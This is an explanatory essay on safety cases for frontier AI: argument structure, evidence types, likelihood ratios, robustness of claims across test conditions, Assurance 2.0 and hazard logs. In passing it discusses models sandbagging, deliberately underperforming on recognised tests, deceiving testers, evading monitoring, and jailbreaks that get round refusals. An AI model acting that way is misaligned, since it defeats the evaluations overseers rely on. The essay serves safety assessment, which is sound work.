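# Safety cases for advanced AI: whether the argument still holds when the evidence changes

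## What a safety case consists of

A safety case is an organised written argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes the case before a large decision, such as opening a plant or releasing an AI model, and a regulator, an auditor or an internal team then reviews it. Unlike a file of test reports, a safety case has to explain why the results justify the conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Because the reasoning is written down, a reviewer can check whether the conclusion still holds if a test result turns out to be weaker than it looked, or if the test conditions no longer apply.

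Safety cases began in British nuclear power. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates their adoption to 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Until then, regulators had mostly written rules and checked compliance. Under the new approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its own plant meets it, which suits industries where the technology changes faster than the rules can. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. Defence and aviation use them too. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted the method because it seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can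 become a paperwork exercise.

The idea of safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, took hold in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how a developer might argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues covered the uses of safety cases in company policy and regulation, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on sketches of safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. Google DeepMind has since published a safety case. However, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the AI work differs greatly from the engineering practice it borrows from.

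### A small case, node by node

A developer who wants to release a language model may have to address the worry that criminals will use it to break into computer systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for this situation, and a simplified version is enough to show all the parts of a safety case.

The top-level claim is the statement about safety that the whole argument is meant to establish, here that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Somebody has to decide what "unacceptable" means before the argument starts. Buhl and colleagues, in a separate sketch, call a risk unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher. Goemans and colleagues kept their threshold qualitative because, they argue, nobody can yet evaluate such a number reliably for frontier AI.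 They admit that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

The claim holds only in a particular setting, which the developer must also describe. Suppose the company keeps the model on its own servers and lets anyone with a free account use it. If the company published the model's weights instead, anyone could copy them, and every part of the argument that relies on switching the model off would fail. Buhl and colleagues' sketch also allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Once actual gains exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

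The top-level claim rests on two sub-claims: the model would not give attackers meaningful help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. The argument also needs a warrant, which is a reason why lower claims or evidence support the claim above them. Here the warrant is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack. This is true by definition, so the developer doesn't have to justify it, though most warrants take much more work to support.

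The branch about conventional attacks shows why. One of the threats in the template is a "technical non-expert" who, with the model's help, finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker up. Testers cannot let a model loose on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks: capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver hunts for a string of characters hidden in a target system. The evidence is then a set of scores below the apprentice's level. For those scores to support the claim about infrastructure, several other things have to be true:

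- The exercises demand the same skills as finding real weaknesses.
- The apprentice's level is right, which ideally means that somebody measured how real apprentices do. (Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as a real attacker.)
- The testers put enough effort into elicitation, that is, into bringing out the most the model can do, with good prompts, tools and extra training on similar tasks.
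- The model was not sandbagging, or performing below its ability.

Goemans and colleagues write each of these as a separate node that needs its own support from experts, baseline experiments or an independent review of the test transcripts.

Nobody can list novel attacks in advance and test for them, so the template relies instead on evidence about the developer's response: monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expanded this branch with invented figures. In their example, the top claim is that detecting a new type of attack and taking the model offline will take at most seven days. Three sub-claims support it, covering incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and the emergency protocol. But all three could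 be true while the model stayed online for a month, if people let time pass between steps. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a warrant that the steps follow one another without delay. With this warrant, the conclusion follows logically from the sub-claims, and a reviewer can see exactly which statement to challenge.

The argument in the same example depends almost entirely on its warrant, which is that past attacks are a fair guide to attacks with AI. The evidence is that no past novel attack has caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection, and the conclusion is that an AI-enabled one will not either. Barrett and colleagues built the fragment to make such dependencies visible, and do not claim that it is a strong argument.

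A doubt of this kind is a defeater if, were it true, the claim would be false or the evidence would no longer support it. If a novice breaks into a water company with the model's help, that is a rebutting defeater, because it directly contradicts the claim. If the testers chose exercises they knew the model was bad at, that is an undercutting defeater, because the scores are accurate and the claim may be true, but the scores are no longer a reason to believe it. Goemans and colleagues list this as a temptation because developers are under commercial pressure to release. Barrett and colleagues use a separate term, undermining, for doubts about the quality of the evidence itself. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) counts inadequate evidence as undercutting too, which is simpler and loses little.

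A developer can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the case so that it no longer applies. Failing that, the developer can knowingly accept the risk, and the defeater becomes a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that some residual doubts will remain, but ask that someone examine each one and make a decision about it.

In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the notation that Goemans and colleagues use, a safety case is a tree of claims with evidence at the leaves and an argument at each joint for why the lower items support the higher one. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club defines in its *GSN Community Standard* (2021), has more symbols. Claims become goals, evidence becomes solutions, and strategies, context, assumptions and justifications have separate shapes. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004),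 on a British combat aircraft, uses GSN.

### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

The cyber case uses only one of the four types of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguish. They explain the types by asking why a robber would not steal a diamond.

- In an inability argument, the developer argues that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting (the robber is an infant).
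- In a control argument, the system might be capable of the harm, but restrictions such as monitoring or isolation prevent it (the robber is in jail).
- In a trustworthiness argument, the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend (the robber does not steal).
- In a deference argument, an AI adviser at least as credible as human decision-makers vouches for the system (the head of the security firm says that the diamond is safe).

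Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. An inability argument is the simplest to make and the first to fail. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would, in their view, probably have some of the dangerous capabilities that an inability argument has to exclude. A control argument holds for longer, but the developer must still show that neither the model nor its users can get around the restrictions, which is itself a smaller inability argument. A jump in a model's hacking skill could therefore defeat an inability argument without defeating a control argument, provided that the skill is no help against the monitoring.

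### What counts as evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, sort the evidence into seven families, among them formal proofs and expert judgement. In arguments about frontier models, these are the main kinds to know:

- Capability tests, in which testers set the model tasks and record whether it can do them. The capture-the-flag scores above are an example.
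- Propensity tests, which concern what the model tends to do when it could act otherwise: whether it keeps to a rule, say, when breaking the rule would get the task done faster.
- Red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to break the safeguards or make the model misbehave.
- The training record: the data and methods that produced the model, and how its skills grew with scale. Goemans and colleagues note that a smooth trend across a model family is some evidence against a sudden jump in capability.
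- Model internals, meaning what researchers can find out from the computations inside the network. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to need more of this, because a strategic model could adapt its behaviour to pass a test.
- Deployment data, such as incidents after release, or how often the model really does refuse harmful requests compared with the rate that the case assumed.

Capability tests matter most for inability arguments, and red-teaming matters most for control arguments. A trustworthiness argument has to draw on propensity tests, the training record and model internals, and the methods for studying these are much less mature.

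Evidence that a model is safe is harder to obtain from these sources than evidence that it is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can show that a model has a dangerous capability just by demonstrating it, but showing that the capability is absent requires explaining why nobody found it. Similarly, AISI counts a red team's failure to break a safeguard as evidence only when it comes with an argument that the attackers were capable and had good reason to try hard.

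### How far one result should move a reviewer

Evidence that fits a claim doesn't support it if the evidence would have looked the same had the claim been false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how well a piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its negation. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A reviewer updates the odds on the claim by multiplying them by this ratio.

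A reviewer might start out thinking that a model is as likely as not to be incapable of some attack, which is odds of 1 to 1. The model then fails a test of that capability. The reviewer estimates that an incapable model would fail 96 times in 100, and that a capable one would fail 24 times in 100 because testers sometimes prompt badly or choose the wrong exercises. Failure is therefore four times as likely if the model is incapable, so the odds that it is incapable become 4 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%. Equivalently, out of 100 incapable and 100 capable models, 120 would fail the test, and 96 of those 120 would be incapable.

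The ratio depends as much on the 24 as on the 96. If capable models failed as often as incapable ones, the ratio would be 1 and the reviewer should stay at 50%. Barrett and colleagues warn that a high final probability may merely reflect a reviewer who was nearly sure beforehand, so they look at how much the evidence changes the probability. The value of a second test depends on how surprising its result would have been, given the first result, if the claim were false. Running the same exercises again adds very little, but different exercises from a different team can add a lot.

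The idea goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who took the logarithm of the ratio as the "weight of evidence". Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on it in a real safety case, and think "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough. In their example, which needs no arithmetic, engineers test a system using an oracle, a device that judges whether each test came out right. As evidence that the oracle is sound, they report that it did well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. A sound oracle and an unsound one could both have done well on the old version, so Bloomfield and Rushby give that evidence a weight of zero unless the engineers know more about how the oracle works.

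## What it means for a claim to survive a change in its evidence

The engineers with the test oracle lost a piece of evidence although nobody found a mistake in it. A safety case can lose evidence in several other ways, and a reviewer has to decide which kind of change to consider before asking whether the conclusion would survive it.

### Four kinds of change

A perturbation of the evidence is any change to the evidence behind a claim. In the simplest kind, an item becomes weaker or drops out of the case. A reviewer of the cyber case might discover that the apprentice's level was guessed without measuring any apprentices. Without rerunning any tests, the reviewer can remove the item or give it less weight, then check whether the remaining evidence is enough to support the claim.

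Testers can also rerun a test under ordinary variations, such as reworded prompts, more attempts per task or a different but equally sensible scoring rule. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that the score may change even though the model hasn't, because a harm rate also depends on how the testers elicited the behaviour, how they scored it, what attack they had in mind and how they sampled. Another team could reasonably make any of these choices differently.

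An adversary may instead choose the conditions to break the claim. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. It may look like an ordinary prompt and differ only in how someone found it. When testers draw a paraphrase at random from a list, the result indicates how the model usually behaves. A red team that tries ten thousand prompts and keeps the one that worked has only shown what is possible, though that may be all that matters for a claim about attackers.

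Finally, evidence can become outdated. The score was correct on the day of the test, but since then users have found better tools or the developer has updated the model. This is a particular problem for companies that build on somebody else's model, which, as Lee and colleagues point out, can change without notice. Nuclear operators in Britain have to plan for this kind of change. The 2026 consultation edition of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* includes new research findings and changes in the vicinity among the reasons to update a case, so a case can go out of date even if the plant hasn't changed. Feakins and colleagues want frontier AI cases to track a system's capabilities throughout its life in the same way.

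### A definition, and some invented numbers

Calling a claim robust means little until somebody says what it is robust to, and by what rule. A full statement needs three things:

- a claim, *C*;
- a declared set of conditions, *S*, which includes the conditions of the original test;
- a decision rule, *D*, which takes the claim and the evidence available under one condition and returns either "justified" or "not justified".

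The claim *C* is robust over *S* if the rule *D* returns "justified" for every condition in *S*. In symbols, *D(C, E(s))* = justified for all *s* in *S*, where *E(s)* is the evidence under condition *s*. An unchanged verdict isn't enough, since a claim that fails under every condition also gets the same verdict each time. If the change removes an item, *E(s)* is the old evidence without that item. If *S* contains only the original test, every justified claim is trivially robust, so what "robust" means depends on which conditions *S* includes.

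Statisticians have long applied the same idea to priors, the probabilities that people start from before they see the evidence. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) describes the view that a statistical decision should be stable under a variety of priors. The reviewer who began at even odds and ended at 80% after a failed capability test would have ended at only 50% if they had begun at odds of 1 to 4. If the claim is accepted at 75%, the same test result would lead the reviewer to accept it in the first case but not in the second.

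An invented example illustrates the rest of the definition. A developer claims that its model completes under 20% of a set of hazardous proxy tasks. Testers run 1,000 such tasks under four conditions, each of which changes one thing from the default setup. In the last condition, they fine-tune the model, giving it extra training to bring out whatever ability it has.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Room below the 20% limit |
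|---|---|---|
| Default | 6% | 14 points |
| Other prompts | 9% | 11 points |
| Better tools | 14% | 6 points |
| Fine-tuning for elicitation | 31% | none (11 points over) |

The claim is not robust under the worst-case definition above, because one failure is enough. A reviewer who took the average would get 15% and accept the claim. The average stays under the limit until fine-tuning gets about 48% of the weight, with the other three conditions sharing the rest equally. An average makes sense for harm that builds up over ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, where it matters how often each condition occurs, but it makes little sense when an attacker can choose the condition, because the attacker will choose the one that gives 31% every time.

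A reviewer can also require scores to stay below the limit by some margin. With a margin of five points, the first three conditions still pass, but with ten, better tools fail as well. The margin is useful mainly against untested changes, such as another year of progress in prompting. The FDA, the American drug regulator, mentions a related method, tipping point analysis, in non-binding guidance on clinical trials. Statisticians use it to work out how wrong their assumptions would have to be before the trial's conclusion changed. The invented model's default score would have to rise by a factor of 3.3 to reach the limit. Better tools raised it by a factor of 2.3, and fine-tuning by a factor of more than five.

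### What to do about the 31%

The developer can reject the claim. The claim above it then loses its support, and the developer has to find another argument, perhaps a control argument based on monitoring. Rejecting the claim does not admit that the model is dangerous, since completing 31% of the proxy tasks may still fall short of what a real attack takes.

The developer can instead narrow the claim to something like "completes under 20% of the tasks with the listed prompts and tools, and without fine-tuning". Claims of this form are common enough that *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the absence of a capability "under a stated evaluation regime" as a separate category. The narrower claim fits the scores, but it may no longer support the claim above it. If that claim was that the model gives attackers no meaningful help, the argument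 no longer covers attackers who can fine-tune the model.

Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because nobody has tried other prompts and better tools together. The testers changed one thing at a time, which the FDA recommends for clinical trials because it lets analysts see which assumption caused a difference. Other prompts raised the score from 6% to 9%, a factor of 1.5. Only another run can show how this effect combines with that of better tools. If the effects multiply, the combined score would be 21% and the narrower claim would fail too. If they add, it would be 17% and the claim would hold.

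The third option is to argue that the fourth condition cannot occur. This argument fails if the weights are published, because anyone with the hardware can then fine-tune the model. It might work for a hosted model if the developer offers no fine-tuning service (or screens what customers do with it) and can show that the weights will not be stolen.

The testers fine-tuned the model both to imitate an attacker and to find out what it can do, and they found that it has the ability. Somebody may later reach that ability with a clever prompt or better tools. The developer therefore has to argue both that nobody will fine-tune the model and that no other method will have the same effect, and the second claim is much harder to support.

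It helps to decide beforehand which result leads to which response. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) contains instructions for an AI adjudicator, which compares published claims with alternative analyses and must choose from a fixed list of verdicts. These include that the claim changed outright, that it kept its truth value but lost scope, that it was stable, and that the test was inconclusive. The instructions include a warning that a numerical difference is not automatically consequential. In the invented example, the score more than doubled, from 6% to 14%, but the verdict stayed the same. If the fine-tuning run had crashed, the right verdict would have been "inconclusive", and the developer could not have counted the claim as having survived.

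### What a robust claim can still lack

"Robust" also has several other meanings. Lee and colleagues complain that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. ONR uses "robust" for a safety case that applies sound principles such as defence in depth. In machine learning, robustness usually means a model's resistance to adversarial inputs, which is probably the easiest meaning to confuse with the one used here. If every team that tries to jailbreak a model succeeds, "Skilled attackers can jailbreak this model" may be a very robust claim, even though the model has no resistance at all. A model might also refuse nearly all jailbreaks while the claim about its refusal rate depends on a single scoring rule. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* gives refusal on "99% of jailbreak variants" as an example of a claim for which developers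 typically withhold both the jailbreaks and the rubric, so outsiders can't check whether it depends on the scoring rule.

Statistical precision is also a separate matter. With 10,000 tasks, the testers could measure the default score of 6% to within half a point, but they would learn nothing more about fine-tuning. A claim can also pass because the test is too small. If the model completes none of ten tasks under any of the four conditions, the claim passes under all four, yet a model with a true rate of 26% would complete none of ten tasks about one time in twenty. A good decision rule therefore requires the upper end of the confidence interval, and not only the score, to be below the limit. On 1,000 tasks, the 14% score passes that rule, with an upper end of about 16%. On 100 tasks, the upper end would be about 22%, and the claim would fail.

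A result can be stable and precise and still measure the wrong thing. XSTest, one of the test suites Kaur reviews, includes 250 safe prompts that measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. A model's score on these prompts could stay the same however testers reworded them and still be no evidence of whether the model helps attackers. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found a similar problem in empirical research. One paper it assessed held up on the direction, size and statistical significance of its effect but failed a check on whether the treatment caused the effect.

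Confidence in the conclusion is also separate from whether the claim survives. A reviewer who is certain that nobody can fine-tune the model, or find another way to the same ability, may be quite confident that it is safe to release even though the original claim failed. Another reviewer may distrust a claim that passed under every declared condition, because the model might have recognised each test and deliberately underperformed.

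Philosophers of science have long asked how much confidence agreement between tests should bring. According to *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022), a tradition that began with Richard Levins in 1966 treats agreement between models with different simplifications as a sign of reliability, but Orzack and Sober undermined that inference. The models may all share a false assumption. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), on the first image of a black hole, therefore argues that agreement counts only to the extent that the evidence is varied, especially in the background assumptions each test needs.

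Pearl (2012), in *Robustness of Causal Claims*, expressed this idea mathematically. He calls a claim robust if it is insensitive to violations of some of its assumptions, and he measures robustness by counting the minimal sets of assumptions from which the claim follows. In his example, *x* affects *y* and *y* affects *z*. Two formulas give the effect of *x* on *y*, but the second needs all the assumptions of the first and some more. If they agree, that is no reason to believe their shared assumption that no hidden factor drives both *x* and *y*. Two formulas also give the effect of *y* on *z*, but they rest on different sets of assumptions, neither containing the other. If those agree, the claim is better supported, because it would take "an unlikely miracle" for both to be wrong and still match.

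The scores of 6%, 9% and 14% in the invented example all reflect the model's ability only if the model was trying. By Pearl's reasoning, three low scores therefore protect against sandbagging hardly better than one, however much the prompts and tools differ. Fine-tuning partly tests whether the model was trying, so it is arguably the most informative of the four conditions, as well as the one under which the claim fails.

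### Should key claims have to be robust?

A claim is key if the top-level claim would lose its support without it. The argument for requiring robustness of such claims goes roughly as follows:

1. A decision to release a model relies on the key claims under the conditions of actual use.
2. Those conditions will differ from the default test conditions, and people can foresee many of the differences.
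3. If a claim fails under a condition that may well arise in use, a good result under the default condition is not enough reason to rely on it.
4. Where the possible harm is severe, relying on a claim without enough reason is worse than waiting or restricting the release.
5. So the developer should show before release that each key claim holds across the foreseeable conditions, or else restrict the use to conditions under which it does.

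Few people would dispute the first two premises. The third is hard to deny once stated, although reporting only the default score in effect ignores it. The fourth is a judgement about how bad each error would be, and Kaur shows how to make it explicit. A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay should allow release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. The FDA comes close to the argument's conclusion in its own field, warning in its guidance that an analysis might not be acceptable for decision-making if analysts cannot comprehensively investigate what happens when their assumptions fail.

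The argument covers only key claims, and a developer can make a claim less important by adding a second support to the case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection that reduce dependence on any single safeguard. If monitoring would catch the misuse anyway, the case can still hold when the 20% claim fails. This works only if the layers do not fail for the same reason, which is Pearl's point about shared assumptions.

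One objection is that the set of conditions is arbitrary, so whoever chooses it can decide the verdict. The claim is robust with six points to spare if the set leaves out fine-tuning, but no claim of this kind could pass if the set included a condition in which the testers give the model the solutions. This is true, but it is mostly a reason to control who chooses the set and when. The developer can derive the conditions from the threat model and declare them before the tests, much as the FDA asks sponsors to specify their sensitivity analyses in advance, and a reviewer can add to the list. People who disagree about the conditions then at least have a written list to discuss. A declared set still can't include conditions that nobody thought of, and there is no good reply to that part of the objection, so a claim called "robust" should always be accompanied by the list of conditions.

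Others object that no developer can meet a worst-case demand, since there is always some worse combination of prompts, tools and training. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a guide from a group of senior nuclear executives called the Safety Directors' Forum, warns that excessive caution multiplies when analysts apply it at every step. With the invented scores, multiplying the effects of prompts, tools and fine-tuning gives an impossible completion rate of 108%. ONR wants caution to offset uncertainty, but suggests checking whether the total caution is still appropriate. The definition above is less demanding, because it considers only the worst case in a finite, declared set. If a model is so capable that its inability claims fail on any sensible set, an inability argument is the wrong kind of argument for that model.

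The strongest objection is that some variations have nothing to do with deployment. A score that nobody could reproduce outside the laboratory seems a poor reason to hold back a useful model. Drug regulators face the same question when a trial analysis assumes something that did not happen. In the FDA's view, it may be important to know how patients would have done if no rescue medication had been available, but it might not be justifiable to ask how patients who stopped because of side effects would have done if they had continued. The FDA expects the sponsor to justify the hypothetical condition.

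The same rule seems right for AI. A developer may exclude fine-tuning from the set, but the exclusion then becomes a claim in the safety case and needs its own evidence about who can access the weights and what other elicitation methods can achieve. A developer who publishes the weights has no such evidence and has to accept the 31%.

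## How strong the evidence and the argument must be

Whether a claim counts as robust depends on the decision rule, and under a lax rule almost any claim counts as justified. Safety engineers and AI safety researchers disagree about how strict the rule should be. The strictest well-developed approach is Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby based on their work on aircraft, nuclear plants and other critical systems.

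### Assurance 2.0

A finished case under Assurance 2.0 must be indefeasible. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this idea from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A standard example is a person who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. The person has a true belief about the time and a reason for it, but learning that the clock had stopped would undermine that reason. A safety case is indefeasible when its authors have dealt with every doubt they found and nobody can think of a credible doubt or change in the evidence that would overturn the conclusion.

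An indefeasible case is still not certain, because it can contain residual doubts. The criterion also has a weakness, since a team that thinks of fewer doubts will satisfy it sooner. Most of the rest of Assurance 2.0 consists of ways to make doubts easier to find.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a finished safety case to be deductive unless that is impossible. A step is deductive if the lower claims guarantee the higher one, and inductive if they only make it likely. Their example is the claim that a test campaign was sound. Three lower claims support it: the oracle is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software that will run. In an AI case, the last of these would be false if the developer fine-tuned the model after the tests. But a test campaign could also go wrong in some fourth way. To make the step deductive, the case's writers add a warrant,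 which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side claim, that nothing else could go wrong, and they then need evidence for it. If they can't close a gap yet, they put in a placeholder side claim that reads "something missing here" and leave it visibly unsupported.

Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a measure of the weight of evidence, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, that turns the likelihood ratio into a score between −1 and 1. For evidence *e* and claim *c*, it is

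(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

On the capability test that incapable models fail 96% of the time and capable models fail 24% of the time, a failure scores 0.72 / 1.20, or 0.6. If capable models failed 90% of the time, the score would drop to about 0.03, and a failure would barely support the claim that a model is incapable, even though incapable models almost always fail.

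Even without numbers, asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false can expose a badly worded claim. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a report that a system "passed N tests" could be true of a very unreliable system, since almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the failures along the way don't count. The claim has to be that the system met N demands in a row without failing, and that no other failures occurred. A report that a model refused 1,000 harmful requests has the same problem unless it also includes how many the model didn't refuse.

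A critic can attach a defeater to any node of the case. It stays on record even after the authors refute it, so later reviewers can see that somebody has already considered the same worry. Scoring a case by how many defeaters it has resolved can mislead, because a single unresolved defeater might be the only one that mattered. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal for such a score, which is written 9|10 for a case that has resolved nine of its ten defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can capture confidence. They have since published a method for calculating probabilities, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), but they treat it as secondary to indefeasibility.

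Few engineers seem to use Assurance 2.0. Barrett and colleagues cite a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence. They still used it for their cyber example because it is among the most developed methods available and can at least be used to compare one part of a case with another.

### Why black-box tests count for so little

AI developers rely on random testing, red-teaming and robustness checks, all of which treat the model as a black box. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that such methods "deliver very low confidence".

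According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that the software met its specification, even though they use quite elementary methods, mostly code review, automated analysis and testing. These methods work because the engineers understand how the software behaves in all circumstances, so a test checks something they already have good reason to believe. Nobody understands a learned model that well, so the argument has to rest entirely on tests. The developer then needs a theory that leads "from something measured to something useful", for example from a score of 6% on hacking exercises to the claim that the model gives attackers no meaningful help. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation lacks such theories.

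The required reliability is also very high. Aviation tolerates about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or one in 114,000 years of continuous operation. Nobody can observe a rate that low by watching the system run. Engineers reach it by building and justifying the system differently, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that trying harder with everyday methods will not be enough. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), also by Bloomfield and Rushby, argues against relying on testing alone.

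They also trace the failures of modern aircraft to requirements that did not cover all the hazards, sometimes because of organisational failures. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the flight-control software reacted to a fault in a single sensor, and nobody had dealt properly with how likely that fault was or what it could cause. The hazards of a general-purpose model are especially hard to analyse because its developer doesn't know what the model will be part of. Testing how the model behaves in chosen situations can't show that those were the right situations to test.

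Bloomfield and Rushby prefer an argument that rules a failure out by design. For example, a civil reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. That is a much better argument than a calculation that a core with enough of it is very unlikely to melt into the wrong shape. For AI, they recommend putting the model inside a system with a guard, a simpler component that checks what the model does and that engineers can assure to a high standard. Guards can have guards of their own. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge the field to focus more on "safe use of AI" and less on "safe AI".

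This is good advice when checking an action is much easier than choosing it, as with a limit on the pressure in a tank. It helps less with a chatbot that answers questions about biology, because judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes about as much understanding as writing the answer. The guard will therefore probably be another learned model, and its developer will have to rely on black-box tests for that model too.

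### Why AI safety researchers accept less

By this standard, AI safety researchers have written almost no finished safety cases, as most of them would agree. Clymer and colleagues wrote their framework to prepare for decisions that companies and regulators had yet to face, and later templates mostly concern hypothetical models. For instance, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers what a developer could argue if it used debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

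According to Buhl and colleagues, developers can already produce rudimentary safety cases from their existing safety frameworks, but cases for future systems will probably need research breakthroughs. The main reason to sketch a case now is to find out which ones. If the argument depends on the model not deceiving its testers, and nobody knows how to show that, researchers have found a problem to work on. Buhl and colleagues also value flexibility, because models, safeguards and knowledge about both are changing quickly, and a demanding standard fixed now might require the wrong things. *Safety cases: A scalable approach to frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) treats even basic matters as open problems. Feakins and colleagues report that these include which notation to use and what the top-level claim should be.

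In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby expect a case to be incomplete early on and accept inductive steps while engineers are still designing the system, as long as the gaps are marked. A sketch is much like a case at that stage, with the placeholders written as research questions. But if a company fills in a template with its own test scores and relies on it to release a model, the gaps that were useful to a researcher become gaps in the argument for the release.

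### Safety through the system's life

Feakins and colleagues, who work in the engineering tradition at the University of York, think the sketches have a more serious fault than being incomplete. Most of them argue that a model is safe to deploy because the developer tested it shortly before release and found nothing wrong. No other safety-critical industry would accept this. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only a small part of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on deployment decisions, and mention only that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training.

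The critique also applies to the reasons for using safety cases at all. Clymer and colleagues recommend them partly because other dangerous industries use them, and so do Buhl and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a reason to copy what those industries actually do. If the AI version keeps the name without the methods, the nuclear industry's record is not evidence in its favour.

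The missing method is mainly hazard analysis. In the standard vocabulary, a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Engineers list the hazards when they start to design a system and keep a log of them until the system is scrapped. They first try to remove each hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and then someone with the authority decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

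Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that knows about chemical and biological weapons. It learned this from its training data, which is too large to clean completely, so the developer can't eliminate the hazard. Training the model on human feedback makes it refuse many harmful requests, but people still get round the refusals, so the developer adds another method, such as training the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and the developer has to record that risk in a log and decide whether to accept it. The log shows that somebody considered the training data while it could still be changed, whereas a test before release would have shown only how often the finished model refused.

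Feakins and colleagues make some smaller complaints that are fair. They point out that in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues later tried to fill that gap. Feakins and colleagues also doubt the habit of counting only catastrophes. Under that habit, a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend might count as a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars. A hazard log would include it from the start, when it is easier to fix.

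Design decisions are weaker evidence for an AI model than for an aircraft, however. An aircraft engineer can predict how a design decision will affect the finished machine, but nobody can yet predict in the same way how a change in training data will affect what a model does under pressure. Bloomfield and Rushby's remark about missing theories therefore applies to the training record as much as to test scores. Records of the development process are still useful because they can be accurate when test results are misleading. If a developer removed most of the dangerous material before training, for example, that is a reason to expect less capability even if the model sandbagged every test.

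### How much rigour a decision needs

Engineers usually let the possible harm determine how rigorous a safety case must be, so not every system needs an indefeasible one. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a safety-critical system with a home fridge, for which a cut-down argument is enough.

The car industry's standard ISO 26262 has an unusually explicit rule for how strong the evidence must be. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability is how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A up to D, with ordinary quality management below A. A fault that locks the steering at speed would get the worst rating on all three scales and require level D. If drivers could usually regain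 control, controllability would improve by one class and the level would fall to C. If controllability stayed the same but the fault mattered only in a rare situation, two classes lower on the exposure scale, the level would fall to B. Higher levels call for more demanding methods and reviewers with greater independence.

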